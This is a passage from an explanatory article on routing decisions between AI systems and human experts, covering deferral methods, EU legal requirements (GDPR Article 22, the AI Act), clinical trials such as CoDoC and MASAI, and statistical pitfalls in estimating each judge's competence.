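| Random choice | 39.2 | 53.4 | 0.7 |

Ranking by boundary regret did best under the first two schemes, but the second method did nearly as well and is much simpler. It uses only the AI system's probability and the threshold, so it doesn't require a model of the radiologist. With equal rewards the threshold is 1/2, where uncertainty is greatest, so the method picks the images on which the network is least certain. With a threshold of 1/6, boundary regret beat it in only 3 of the 25 pairs and tied in the other 22. A clinic could reasonably start by reviewing the cases closest to its threshold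 and model its doctors' answers later.

The trained deferral rule did poorly with equal rewards partly because of the type of model used. A small decision tree trained for the same purpose gained 80.0 points instead of 28.9.

The network was also inaccurate. With equal rewards, 100 randomly chosen reviews corrected 39 more decisions than they made wrong, so the network must have been wrong on at least 39% of images by the radiologists' standard. Review would help much less with a good classifier. In a separate test with highly accurate classifiers of small photographs, 94.5–96.9% of the strongest disagreements had no boundary regret under any of the three schemes.

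The rewards assigned to outcomes matter more than which of the two best methods is used. When Shah and colleagues ranked the images with equal rewards but scored the results with treatment worth 5, the gain from 100 reviews fell by about 30 points per 1,000 images. The two rankings selected entirely different images for review, even with a budget of 200. A clinic that never discusses how bad a missed disease is compared with a false alarm still makes that judgment implicitly, and it determines which patients a doctor sees.

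The method is sensitive to errors in the probabilities too. In simulated yes-or-no problems, the researchers changed the AI system's odds by a factor of about 2.7, enough to turn a probability of 20% into 40%. About half of the cases where review had no value then appeared worth reviewing.

These comparisons assume that every review takes equally long. If review times differ, the clinic should rank cases by value per minute. A case worth 0.24 points that takes six minutes should come after one worth 0.15 points that takes three.

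### Dividing work among several people

A budget for the whole team isn't enough if its members have different strengths. If one analyst is the best on every case, a rule that always picks the best judge gives that analyst all the work. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for fraud detection.

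Suppose two alerts remain today and two analysts can each take one. Analyst 1 is right 95% of the time on alerts like the first and 90% on alerts like the second. Analyst 2 is right 90% and 60% of the time. Giving the first alert to analyst 1 and the second to analyst 2 yields an expected 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55 right answers. The opposite assignment yields 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80. The first alert should therefore go to analyst 2, even though analyst 1 is better at it, because analyst 1's advantage is only 5 percentage points on the first alert but 30 on the second.

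Alves and colleagues therefore assign a whole batch at once, such as a day's alerts. One model estimates each analyst's chance of being right on each alert, and another does the same for the AI system. A solver then searches for the assignment with the highest expected number of correct decisions, giving each alert to one analyst or the AI system and keeping within each analyst's limit. The models are trained without these limits, so the team can change them daily, for example when analysts are on holiday. The researchers give more weight to training cases where a mistake would cost more. In their main scenario, missing a fraud is about 17.5 times as bad as rejecting an honest customer, which implies rejecting any application with more than a 5.4% chance of fraud.

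Alves and colleagues tested the method on synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones, with nine simulated analysts. In the main scenario with the smaller set of alerts, the cost per 100 alerts, measured in missed frauds, was 4.58 when the classifier decided everything and 4.0 with random assignment. An earlier deferral method, which passes an alert to the next-best analyst when the best one has no capacity left, reduced the cost to 3.63, and the new method reduced it to 3.40. They report an average reduction of 8.4%, which is roughly the gap between the two deferral methods over all six scenarios. The improvement over the earlier method was significant in five of the six.

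The test is weaker evidence about a router that sends most cases to an AI system, because analysts handled about nine-tenths of the alerts. The researchers gave every judge, including the classifier, about a tenth of them to check how well the method modelled each analyst. Real analysts may also be harder to predict than the simulated ones in the test.

Workload limits are also a reason not to train the classifier and the router together. A classifier trained that way does worst on the cases it normally defers, which it would have to decide if the doctor were ill. Alves and colleagues prefer to train the two separately for this reason. They also warn that a router may make the best analyst's record look worse by giving that person the hardest cases. They suggest occasionally assigning everyone some random cases and comparing people on those.

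### When experts have a queue

A daily limit ignores how long each case waits. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, deferred cases join a queue, and each one adds to the delay for those behind it. The paper derives a rule that compares two costs:

defer if (1 − AI system's accuracy) × cost of a wrong answer > cost of a review + cost of the extra waiting

The last term grows with the queue, so the AI system has to be less reliable before a case is worth deferring.

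The main simulations set a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. One case arrives every round, but the experts finish a case in only 35% of rounds. If there were no penalty for waiting, the router should defer whenever the AI system's accuracy is below 75%. With the waiting penalty included, the paper's formulas give the following cut-offs for the last round, when a new case can't delay any later ones.

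| Cases already waiting | Defer if the AI system's accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 7 | 9% |

The cut-offs are the same or lower in earlier rounds. A case that would go to an expert on a quiet morning may therefore stay with the AI system on a busy afternoon. This is efficient but would be hard to explain to a patient, and a clinic might prefer to hire more staff or set a minimum standard that doesn't depend on the queue.

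Only reviewed cases show whether the AI system was right, so the paper's algorithm starts with a worst-case estimate of the system's accuracy at each confidence level and raises it as evidence comes in. Otherwise, a few lucky early answers could cause the router to permanently stop sending some type of case to humans.

Taking the AI system's confidence at face value worked reasonably well on mathematics problems but badly on medical exam questions. When all 20 of a small language model's answers to a medical question agreed, they were right only 79% of the time. Over the whole simulation, a router that trusted this agreement had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best learning algorithm.

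The experts in this model are always right, and the queues are simulated. Real experts make mistakes, perhaps more when the queue is long and they are tired. That would be another reason to defer less at busy times.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The law can require human involvement even when review would rarely change the action. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the law is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

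An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Decisions based on health data, which would include a clinic's photographs, need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

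The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's highest court, the CJEU. A woman known as OQ was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her only in broad terms how it calculated her score. It argued that it only provided information and that customers such as banks made the decisions.

The CJEU disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU also wanted to close the loophole that would exist if only the bank counted as making a decision. The agency wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it. The CJEU added that Article 22 is a prohibition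 in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains.

If a bank's router leaves most loan applications to an AI system, each of those decisions needs one of the three exceptions. Sending the remaining applications to a loan officer doesn't remove this requirement, because each applicant holds the right individually. The bank also has to give applicants meaningful information about the logic involved, which would probably include how the router assigns applications to the AI system.

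Deferring a case to a person does not necessarily make the decision human. If loan officers see the AI system's score and follow it almost every time, the reasoning in the SCHUFA case suggests that the score may be the real decision. The ruling concerned a score passed from one company to another, so it is less certain to apply to a bank's own staff. A bank could reduce the risk by having officers assess the application before they see the score, and by recording how often they depart from the score.

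Applicants who use their right to human intervention also take up staff time that the router doesn't control. Suppose the AI system decides 600 applications and refuses 200, and one in ten of those refused asks for a human. Bank staff then have 20 more reviews to do, all on cases where the router's estimates favoured the AI system. These reviews may still be worthwhile, since people who contest a refusal are more likely than others to have a good reason or new information.

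A bank could also let the AI system approve loans and send every likely refusal to an officer. Approvals have legal effects too, so they would still need an exception, but few successful applicants would contest them.

These rules apply in the EU. In the UK, Articles 22A–22D have replaced Article 22, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

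The EU's AI Act adds a separate duty for systems it classifies as high-risk. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something goes wrong, override an output and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and how people use it.

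In general, this doesn't require a human to approve each decision, so a router may send most cases to a high-risk AI system as long as someone can monitor those cases and step in. Showing staff only the deferred cases would probably not be enough, because nobody could override a decision they never saw. The people monitoring the system should also be able to lower the cut-off for deferral, or send everything to humans, if the AI system starts to fail.

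Remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, has a stricter rule that at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A confirmation tree, which accepts an answer once one human agrees with the AI system, wouldn't satisfy that rule. For law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate.

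These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. The earlier date would probably apply to a system that scores loan applicants and the later one to a skin classifier sold as a medical device. The postponement doesn't affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies to both.

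### Who answers for errors

When a router gives a case to an AI system and the answer is wrong, the fault may lie with the system's developer, the organisation that set the threshold or the person assigned to oversee the system. The AI Act requires the developer to make oversight possible, and a clinic or bank using the system to follow the developer's instructions. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the clinic or bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Naming a junior employee who isn't allowed to overrule the system therefore doesn't meet this duty.

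*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes this division, arguing that the law focuses on developers and doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. Even with a well-designed system, a hospital can create automation bias by giving a doctor 30 seconds per case.

Under the GDPR, the organisation responsible for processing personal data must be able to show that it follows the rules. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a company that only supplies a score can have duties of its own, even if someone else signs the decision. Who must compensate a patient whose melanoma the AI system missed depends on law outside Article 22 of the GDPR and Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, such as the rules on negligence and defective products. Those rules can differ between countries.

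A clinic or bank should therefore decide in advance who judges how much worse one kind of error is than another, and who may change the threshold. For each case, it should record the route, the AI system's probability, the threshold in force and the name of anyone who reviewed the answer. If the router considers the length of the queue, the record should include that too, since the same patient might have been sent to a doctor an hour earlier, when the queue was shorter.

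## Testing the router before it is trusted

A router that seems well designed can still fail in a clinic if its competence estimates are wrong or if people behave differently once it is running. Its builders should compare it with simpler arrangements, starting in settings where a failure harms nobody.

### Five baselines

A *baseline* is a simpler arrangement that the router has to beat to be worth using. Each of these exposes a different mistake.

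| Baseline | What it means if the router does no better |
|---|---|
| The human decides every case | The AI system has brought no improvement in accuracy |
| The AI system decides every case | The human answers take time without adding accuracy |
| Both judges get equal weight | The competence estimates are no use |
| The judge with the best past record decides every case | The router may know which judge is better overall, but not on which cases |
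| Random routing with the same share of human decisions | A lottery would choose the human's cases just as well |

Suppose an AI system is right on 900 of 1,000 test cases and a human on 800. A router sends 200 cases to the human and gets 890 right in total. Sending 200 random cases to the human would get 0.8 × 900 + 0.2 × 800 = 880 right on average. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) calculates its random-routing baseline this way. If the human and the AI system only answer yes or no, weighting them equally means tossing a coin whenever they disagree, which gets 850 right on average. The router beats the human, the coin toss and random routing, but not the AI system alone. It has found cases on which the human is only slightly worse than the AI system, but not enough on which the human is better. The hybrid confirmation tree had a similar weakness. It beat a vote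 of humans on six tasks but lost to the AI system alone on all six.

Comparing the system with the human alone matters more when the router defers often. In a house-price experiment in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), the router deferred 91% of cases to a single expert, so nearly all of the system's answers came from that expert. Reporting results for several deferral rates also helps. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) shows accuracy moving from the model's level to the best expert's as deferral increases, and exceeding both only over a range of intermediate settings.

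The analyst should choose the best single judge using earlier cases, not the test cases. If nine equally good doctors, each right 80% of the time, judge 100 cases, the luckiest will typically score about 86%. Choosing that doctor after seeing the scores would set a baseline that a clinic, which has to choose in advance, could not expect to reach.

A small test can't reliably show whether a router does better than the AI system alone. Their results differ only on cases that the router defers to a human and on which the human and the AI system disagree. In the earlier example with type A and type B cases, the router got 910 right and the AI system 850, and the gain of 60 came entirely from 144 such cases. Luck alone would rarely produce a gain above 24, so that result is convincing. In a test of only 100 cases, the same router would gain on about ten and lose on about four, which could easily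 be luck.

### Past cases and the example of CoDoC

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out a common order of tests for medical AI. Developers first test the system on past cases, including cases from other places and later dates. They then run it silently beside current practice, try it with a few clinicians, and compare it with current practice in a randomised trial. Monitoring continues after the trial.

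Testing the router on past cases takes few resources and harms no one. The analyst sets up the router on some cases and tests it on others, as with the classical model's weights. CoDoC, a router from Google and DeepMind, is a well-known example, though now mostly of historical interest. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and a journal version followed in July 2023.

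CoDoC works with a finished AI system that nobody can retrain. For each past case, it needs the AI system's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. It then estimates whether the clinician or the AI system would do better at each score. A number between 0 and 1 sets how much sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) counts compared with specificity (the share of healthy women cleared).

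Suppose one band of scores contains 10% of all women with cancer and 5% of all women without it. The AI system would recall all of them for more tests. A radiologist would recall 70% of those with cancer and clear 90% of those without it. Deferring this band to the radiologist loses 3 percentage points of sensitivity and gains 4.5 points of specificity. If the two count equally, the band should go to the radiologist. If sensitivity has a weight of 0.7 and specificity 0.3, the weighted loss (2.1) outweighs the weighted gain (1.35), and the AI system should handle the band.

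The main test used mammograms of 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. In the UK, two people read each mammogram, with a further opinion if needed. The random-routing row is calculated from the other figures.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human reader | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
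| AI system alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| Random routing to the first reader | 64.6% | 93.7% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

CoDoC beats every baseline here on specificity at about the same sensitivity. The gain over random routing is especially informative. The first reader is slightly worse than the AI system overall but good at clearing some of the women the AI would wrongly recall.

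Dvijotham and colleagues report that their system produced 25% fewer false positives than two readers with arbitration. The specificities in the table imply a reduction closer to 20%, which would still be valuable alongside two-thirds less reading.

Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as hypothetical, and nobody's care depended on CoDoC in these tests. The radiologists had made their decisions years earlier, without knowing that a router might select their cases. A radiologist who receives only the difficult mammograms may become more suspicious or more tired, and researchers can't measure that change from past decisions.

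Past cases are even less informative when the outcome depends on the decision, as with loans that a bank refuses. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) adds the example of interest rates on small loans, where a lender's records don't show what a different rate would have earned. The paper's method trains a router from such records, but a tester can't simply replay the cases and count how often the human or the AI was right.

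### Silent running

In a silent trial, the router or AI system processes new cases as they arrive, but nobody acts on its answers. *AI as an intervention* recommends this as a safe way to learn how a model performs in real conditions that differ from those in its training.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, show why this testing is worth the effort. They first tested Google's mammography AI on past cases from 115,973 women at five UK screening services. It flagged 54.1% of the cancers that appeared within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. They then ran it silently at 12 London screening sites belonging to two services. The table shows the share of women each would have recalled.

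| | First human reader | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Silent running, service 1 | 3.8% | 11.3% |
| Silent running, service 2 | 5.3% | 12.3% |
| Service 1 after a change of threshold | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Service 2 after a change of threshold | 4.7% | 10.0% |

The AI system was as good as before at ranking breasts with cancer above those without. But its threshold came from 2016 data, and by 2023 that threshold flagged far too many women. If the system had been live, thousands of women could have faced needless further review before anyone corrected it. A router with thresholds set on old cases could fail the same way, sending people many more or fewer cases than planned.

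Silent running also uncovers more mundane problems. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran a different AI system at a Scottish screening service. A coding error in an old computer system kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI. The AI also rejected about a tenth of the examinations it received because they fell outside its intended use. A router needs a rule for cases like these, and the simplest is to send them through the usual human process.

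Part of that study was live. People reviewed 1,345 cases in which the AI system flagged a woman whom the routine readings had cleared. They dismissed 96% of the flags, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. Tests on past cases often count every AI flag on a mammogram with cancer as a cancer found. That may be too optimistic, because people have to act on the flag and may dismiss it.

de Vries and colleagues also used the AI system's answers to simulate several ways of dividing the work. In their main arrangement, the AI system replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman needed no recall, and people reviewed its extra flags as in the live part. This would have found 10.4% more cancers and cut human reading by up to 31%. But the simulation assumes that radiologists read just as well when their workload changes, and it can't fully show how they would respond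 to sharing the work with an AI system.

Silent trials have no agreed standard, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. A clinic should at least write down beforehand how long the silent period will last, which baselines it will use and what result would make it stop. Otherwise it's tempting to keep adjusting the threshold until one week's results look good.

### MASAI, a randomised trial

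Only a trial in which people act on the router's decisions can show how it affects patients. The largest relevant trial is MASAI, in Sweden's national breast screening programme. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists.

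In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with scores of 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only after their own reading. If a mammogram was in the riskiest 1%, they were to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

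This differs from the routers considered so far, because a human decided every case. The AI score determined only how many radiologists looked.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Screening found 29% more cancers per woman in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. Many of the additional cancers were small and might never have caused harm, but the increase included some aggressive types, and the lowest grade of cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase.

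The main result, the rate of *interval cancers*, took longer. These are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance that the top of the interval could be as high as 1.20, so the AI-supported method passed narrowly.

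Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". There were 11 fewer in the AI group, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The trial did show that radiologists' work could be cut by nearly half without making interval cancers much more common, which is impressive. Sensitivity was also significantly higher in the AI group, at 80.5% against 73.8%. But sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so finding harmless cancers would raise it too. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the trial's published analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

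MASAI included only one of the five baselines, current human practice, so it can't separate the effect of the routing from that of the scores and marks shown to the radiologists. Removing a second reader is unlikely to increase cancer detection by itself, so the extra detections probably came from the scores and marks. A third group, in which a random 93% of mammograms got a single reading without AI help, would have shown how much the AI contributed overall, but it would have been hard to justify to the women in it.

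### Leaving cases entirely to the AI system

A Spanish trial, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), went further. It covered 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. The AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10 and classed those scoring 1 to 7 as normal without a radiologist reading them (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Two radiologists with AI support read the rest. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the AI system cleared 19,917 examinations alone, or 64% of the total.

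Reading workload fell by 63.6%, and the number of cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. However, 14.8% more women were recalled, and the trial did not show that recalls stayed acceptably close to the standard rate. The additional recalls came from ordinary digital mammography. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, recalls and cancers found remained stable.

The AI system cleared nearly two-thirds of examinations, but two radiologists also read every examination separately in the usual way, which protected the women from the system's mistakes. This paired design allows a precise comparison because both methods are applied to the same cases. But it can't compare what happens to women afterwards, as MASAI did, because each woman went through both methods. A randomised trial with interval cancers as its main outcome would be the natural next test of this kind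 of routing.

Medicine has already tried handing decisions over to AI completely. Sánchez describes a trial in which an AI system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye damage without a specialist checking its answers. It caught 87.2% of those with the condition and cleared 90.7% of those without. These figures met the targets set in advance, but they don't show whether a router would have done better by passing some patients to a specialist.

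### Handing over or giving advice

Clinics often prefer to show the AI system's answer to a doctor, who then decides. This requires the doctor to combine two sources of evidence correctly, although it sounds safer than handing cases over.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved diagnoses, but the AI predictions did not do so consistently. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment and treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image. Given these errors, the researchers calculated that it would usually be best to assign a case to either a radiologist or the AI system alone, and rarely to a radiologist with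 AI advice.

Handing each case to either the radiologist or the AI works better here because nobody has to combine their judgments. The router needs estimates of which one is better on which cases, but it can learn these from records, whereas each radiologist would have to unlearn a habit to combine the judgments well.

This doesn't contradict MASAI, where radiologists with AI support found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. A radiologist can check a marked spot on an image more easily than a bare probability. MASAI also had no group in which the AI system decided alone, so it can't show whether handing decisions to the AI would have done better still.

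*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were in decision-making tasks, and results were significantly better in content-creation tasks. Combining the two helped when humans alone were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

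The analysis is mostly about advice and offers little evidence about routing, because in more than 95% of the systems a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. It also compares each team with the better of the human and the AI, chosen after the results were known, which is a demanding standard. The combinations did better than humans alone on average, although the analysis is sometimes taken as evidence against human-AI teams in general.

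Later studies with language models fit the pattern. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), 42 people forecast real events with help from one of four AI models. Ming measures their errors as Brier scores multiplied by 100.

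| | People | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | – | 5.5 |
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to confirm their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Questioned and developed the AI's answer | 9 | 3.8 |

Averaged over all 42 people, the error with AI help is 13.6, barely better than without it. Those who used the AI to confirm a guess did worse than someone who always says 50%, which would give an error of 25. The people who worked through the problem with the AI were the only group to beat the AI. This was a small pilot, and Ming sorted people into groups afterwards by how they had worked, so it doesn't show that teaching the successful method would help everyone else. But it suggests that an average can hide a few people who are much better judges, and that a router should treat them separately.

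Letting people and AI trade in the same market may work better than having one advise the other. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, ran prediction markets on whether 30 published findings would hold up in new studies. Markets with both people and trained software traders generally matched or beat those with software alone, except in marketing and education. Each field had only five findings, so one surprising result could change which type of market looks better in that field.

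Google DeepMind has tested routing and advice on the same kind of task, checking whether statements in AI outputs are true. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from people and from an AI rater. They accepted the AI rater's rating when its confidence was high and the human rating when its confidence was low. The combined ratings were more accurate than the human or AI ratings alone.

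Giving the people an AI assistant improved their accuracy further, but they relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only the search results and evidence it had found helped them better judge when to trust it. When a clinic passes a case to a doctor, it could likewise show her similar past images or relevant test results without the AI system's diagnosis.

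### When the AI system pulls ahead

As AI systems improve, the AI system alone becomes the baseline that matters, because the human alone becomes easy to beat. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI compared its diagnostic system with generalist physicians on simulated cases that required asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI system was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

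A router that could send only whole categories of "very hard" or "typical" cases would give both to the AI system. There may still be cases within them that should go to the physicians. The AI system was wrong on 17% of the very hard cases, and the physicians could in principle have been right on all of those or on none. If the errors were independent, the physicians would have been right and the AI system wrong in about 6% of all very hard cases, and the reverse would have been true in 53%. So when only one of them was right, it would have been the physicians about one time in ten. To be useful, a router would have to recognise a group of cases in which the physicians are more likely to be right than the AI system.

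CoDoC's results on tuberculosis suggest that routing cases to radiologists can sometimes improve results even when the AI outperforms them. Dvijotham and colleagues tested five commercial AI systems on chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, and all five were significantly better than the radiologists. Routing some X-rays to a radiologist still raised the specificity of three systems by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, but it didn't help the two strongest.

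The researchers then checked whether a better router could have helped those two. They let CoDoC use up to ten separate bands of scores and fit them directly to the test answers, which is normally not allowed. Even so, it hardly improved on the AI systems alone. Any clinic can run this check before spending money on a router. If a rule fitted to the answers can't beat the AI system, no rule fitted without them will do so on those cases using the same information. If it can, its gain is only an upper limit, since some of it will come from fitting noise.

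The check covers only the information the router receives, which for CoDoC is the AI system's score. A router that also knew whether the doctor had treated the patient for years might still find cases that should go to her. Microsoft's simulated cases gave physicians little chance to use such knowledge, because they could learn only what was in the case file. The gap in a real clinic could be smaller, though a gap of 47 percentage points could shrink a lot without closing.

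The cases that humans still judge better also become harder to find as they become rarer. Suppose they make up 2% of all cases, and the AI system is right on 60% of them and the human on 80%. If their errors are independent, a clinic would need about 85 such cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which means collecting answers from both the human and the AI system on more than 4,000 cases. Sending exactly the right 2% to the human would raise overall accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. That gain could justify the effort for a national screening programme, but not for a shop sorting product photographs.

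## When competence estimates rest on thin or misleading evidence

In the thousand-case example, a router that knew how accurate each judge was on each type of case got 910 cases right. Suppose it now sends a share e of each type to the wrong judge. That lowers the chance of a right decision from 95% to 85% on each misrouted type A case, and from 85% to 70% on each misrouted type B case. Misrouting everything would lose 60 right answers on each type, so

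right decisions = 910 − 120e

With 20% of cases misrouted, the router gets 886 right. At 50% it gets 850 right, no better than either judge alone, and above 50% it does worse than either.

An estimate can be wrong without misrouting any cases. If the analyst thinks the AI system is right on 88% of type A cases instead of 95%, the AI system still beats the human's 85% and keeps those cases. But if the estimate is 84%, all 600 type A cases go to the human and the total drops to 850. The expected loss is the chance of choosing the wrong judge multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the judges. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) applies the same measure, called *regret*, to choosing between two treatments. When the difference is small, the wrong choice is easy to make but the loss is small too, so the analyst should worry most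 about large differences that the record might not show.

### Small samples and false specialists

Suppose one judge is truly 10 percentage points more accurate than another, and on 20% of cases one is right and the other is wrong. The better judge is then the only one right on 15% of cases, and the worse judge on 5%. The other 80% of cases don't help show which judge is better, because both are right or both are wrong. After n test cases, the observed gap has a standard error of about 44/√n points, and the normal approximation gives these chances of ranking the judges in the wrong order.

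| Test cases | Standard error of the gap | Chance of the wrong ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.8 points | 23% |
| 50 | 6.2 points | 5% |
| 100 | 4.4 points | 1% |

An exact calculation for ten cases shows that the worse judge scores higher 12% of the time and the two judges tie 24% of the time. If a coin toss settles ties, the worse judge is chosen about 24% of the time.

Choosing the better performer separately for each subject repeats this risk in every subject. Suppose the AI system is 10 points more accurate than the human in all of 20 subjects, and the analyst has ten test cases in each. Picking the apparent winner in each subject would wrongly assign about five subjects to the human and lower average accuracy by 2.3 points. If the analyst pooled all 200 cases, the human would come out ahead less than one time in a thousand. This is probably why Zheng and Zhang got better results from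 one weight per model than from separate weights for each subject when they had only five seeds per subject.

The winning scores are also too high, as the score of the luckiest of several equally good doctors would be. Even with only two judges, each right 80% of the time, the higher of their scores on ten independent cases averages 87%. This is the *winner's curse*, named after auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska, in which the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. The paper also notes that a selector that ignores differences in noise picks too few candidates from the less noisy group. For example, a doctor with ten test cases is more likely to have an outstanding score than an equally good colleague with 200.

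A large dataset doesn't necessarily protect against this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) argues that the worst situation is "medium data", which is enough to fit a model that looks accurate and well calibrated on average, but too little to check the resulting decisions directly. Even if the model overestimates results for only a few kinds of case, an optimiser will select exactly those. A router trained on a few thousand cases could easily be in this position.

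### One answer per case is not enough for an AI system

An AI system that gives different answers on different runs adds noise to estimates of its competence. Suppose two language models are each right 80% of the time on every question, independently of each other. A router that has to choose between them before seeing their answers can't do better than 80%. If a tester runs each model once, though, at least one of them will be right on 96% of the questions, which can be mistaken for the accuracy a good router could reach. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) separates these two figures. It also shows that the best of M estimated success rates, each based on k independent runs, exceeds the true best by at most √(ln M / 2k) on average. For 11 models and 30 runs of each, that limit is 20 percentage points, which is too loose to correct a score with, and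 it shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

*When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) measured how much the results for one pair of models depended on which single run the researchers kept. The share of problems that at least one model got right varied from 95.2% to 98.0%, while choosing the better model for each problem would have gained only an estimated 0.58 points over always using the stronger one. Routers also learn this noise from their training data. *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions* (2026) reports on 100 routers with the same design and questions, each trained on a different set of single runs, and their test performance varied noticeably.

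An analyst can test the evidence for a subject by retraining the router on different runs, or on different halves of the record. If the subject moves from one judge to the other, the evidence is too weak to act on.

### Test cases that share a cause

The classical model's accuracy score assumes that seed questions are independent. In one study of political violence, eight seed questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, one for each region of the world. If violence unexpectedly rose everywhere that year, an expert with well-chosen ranges would miss in many regions, and the score would count that one surprise as several mistakes.

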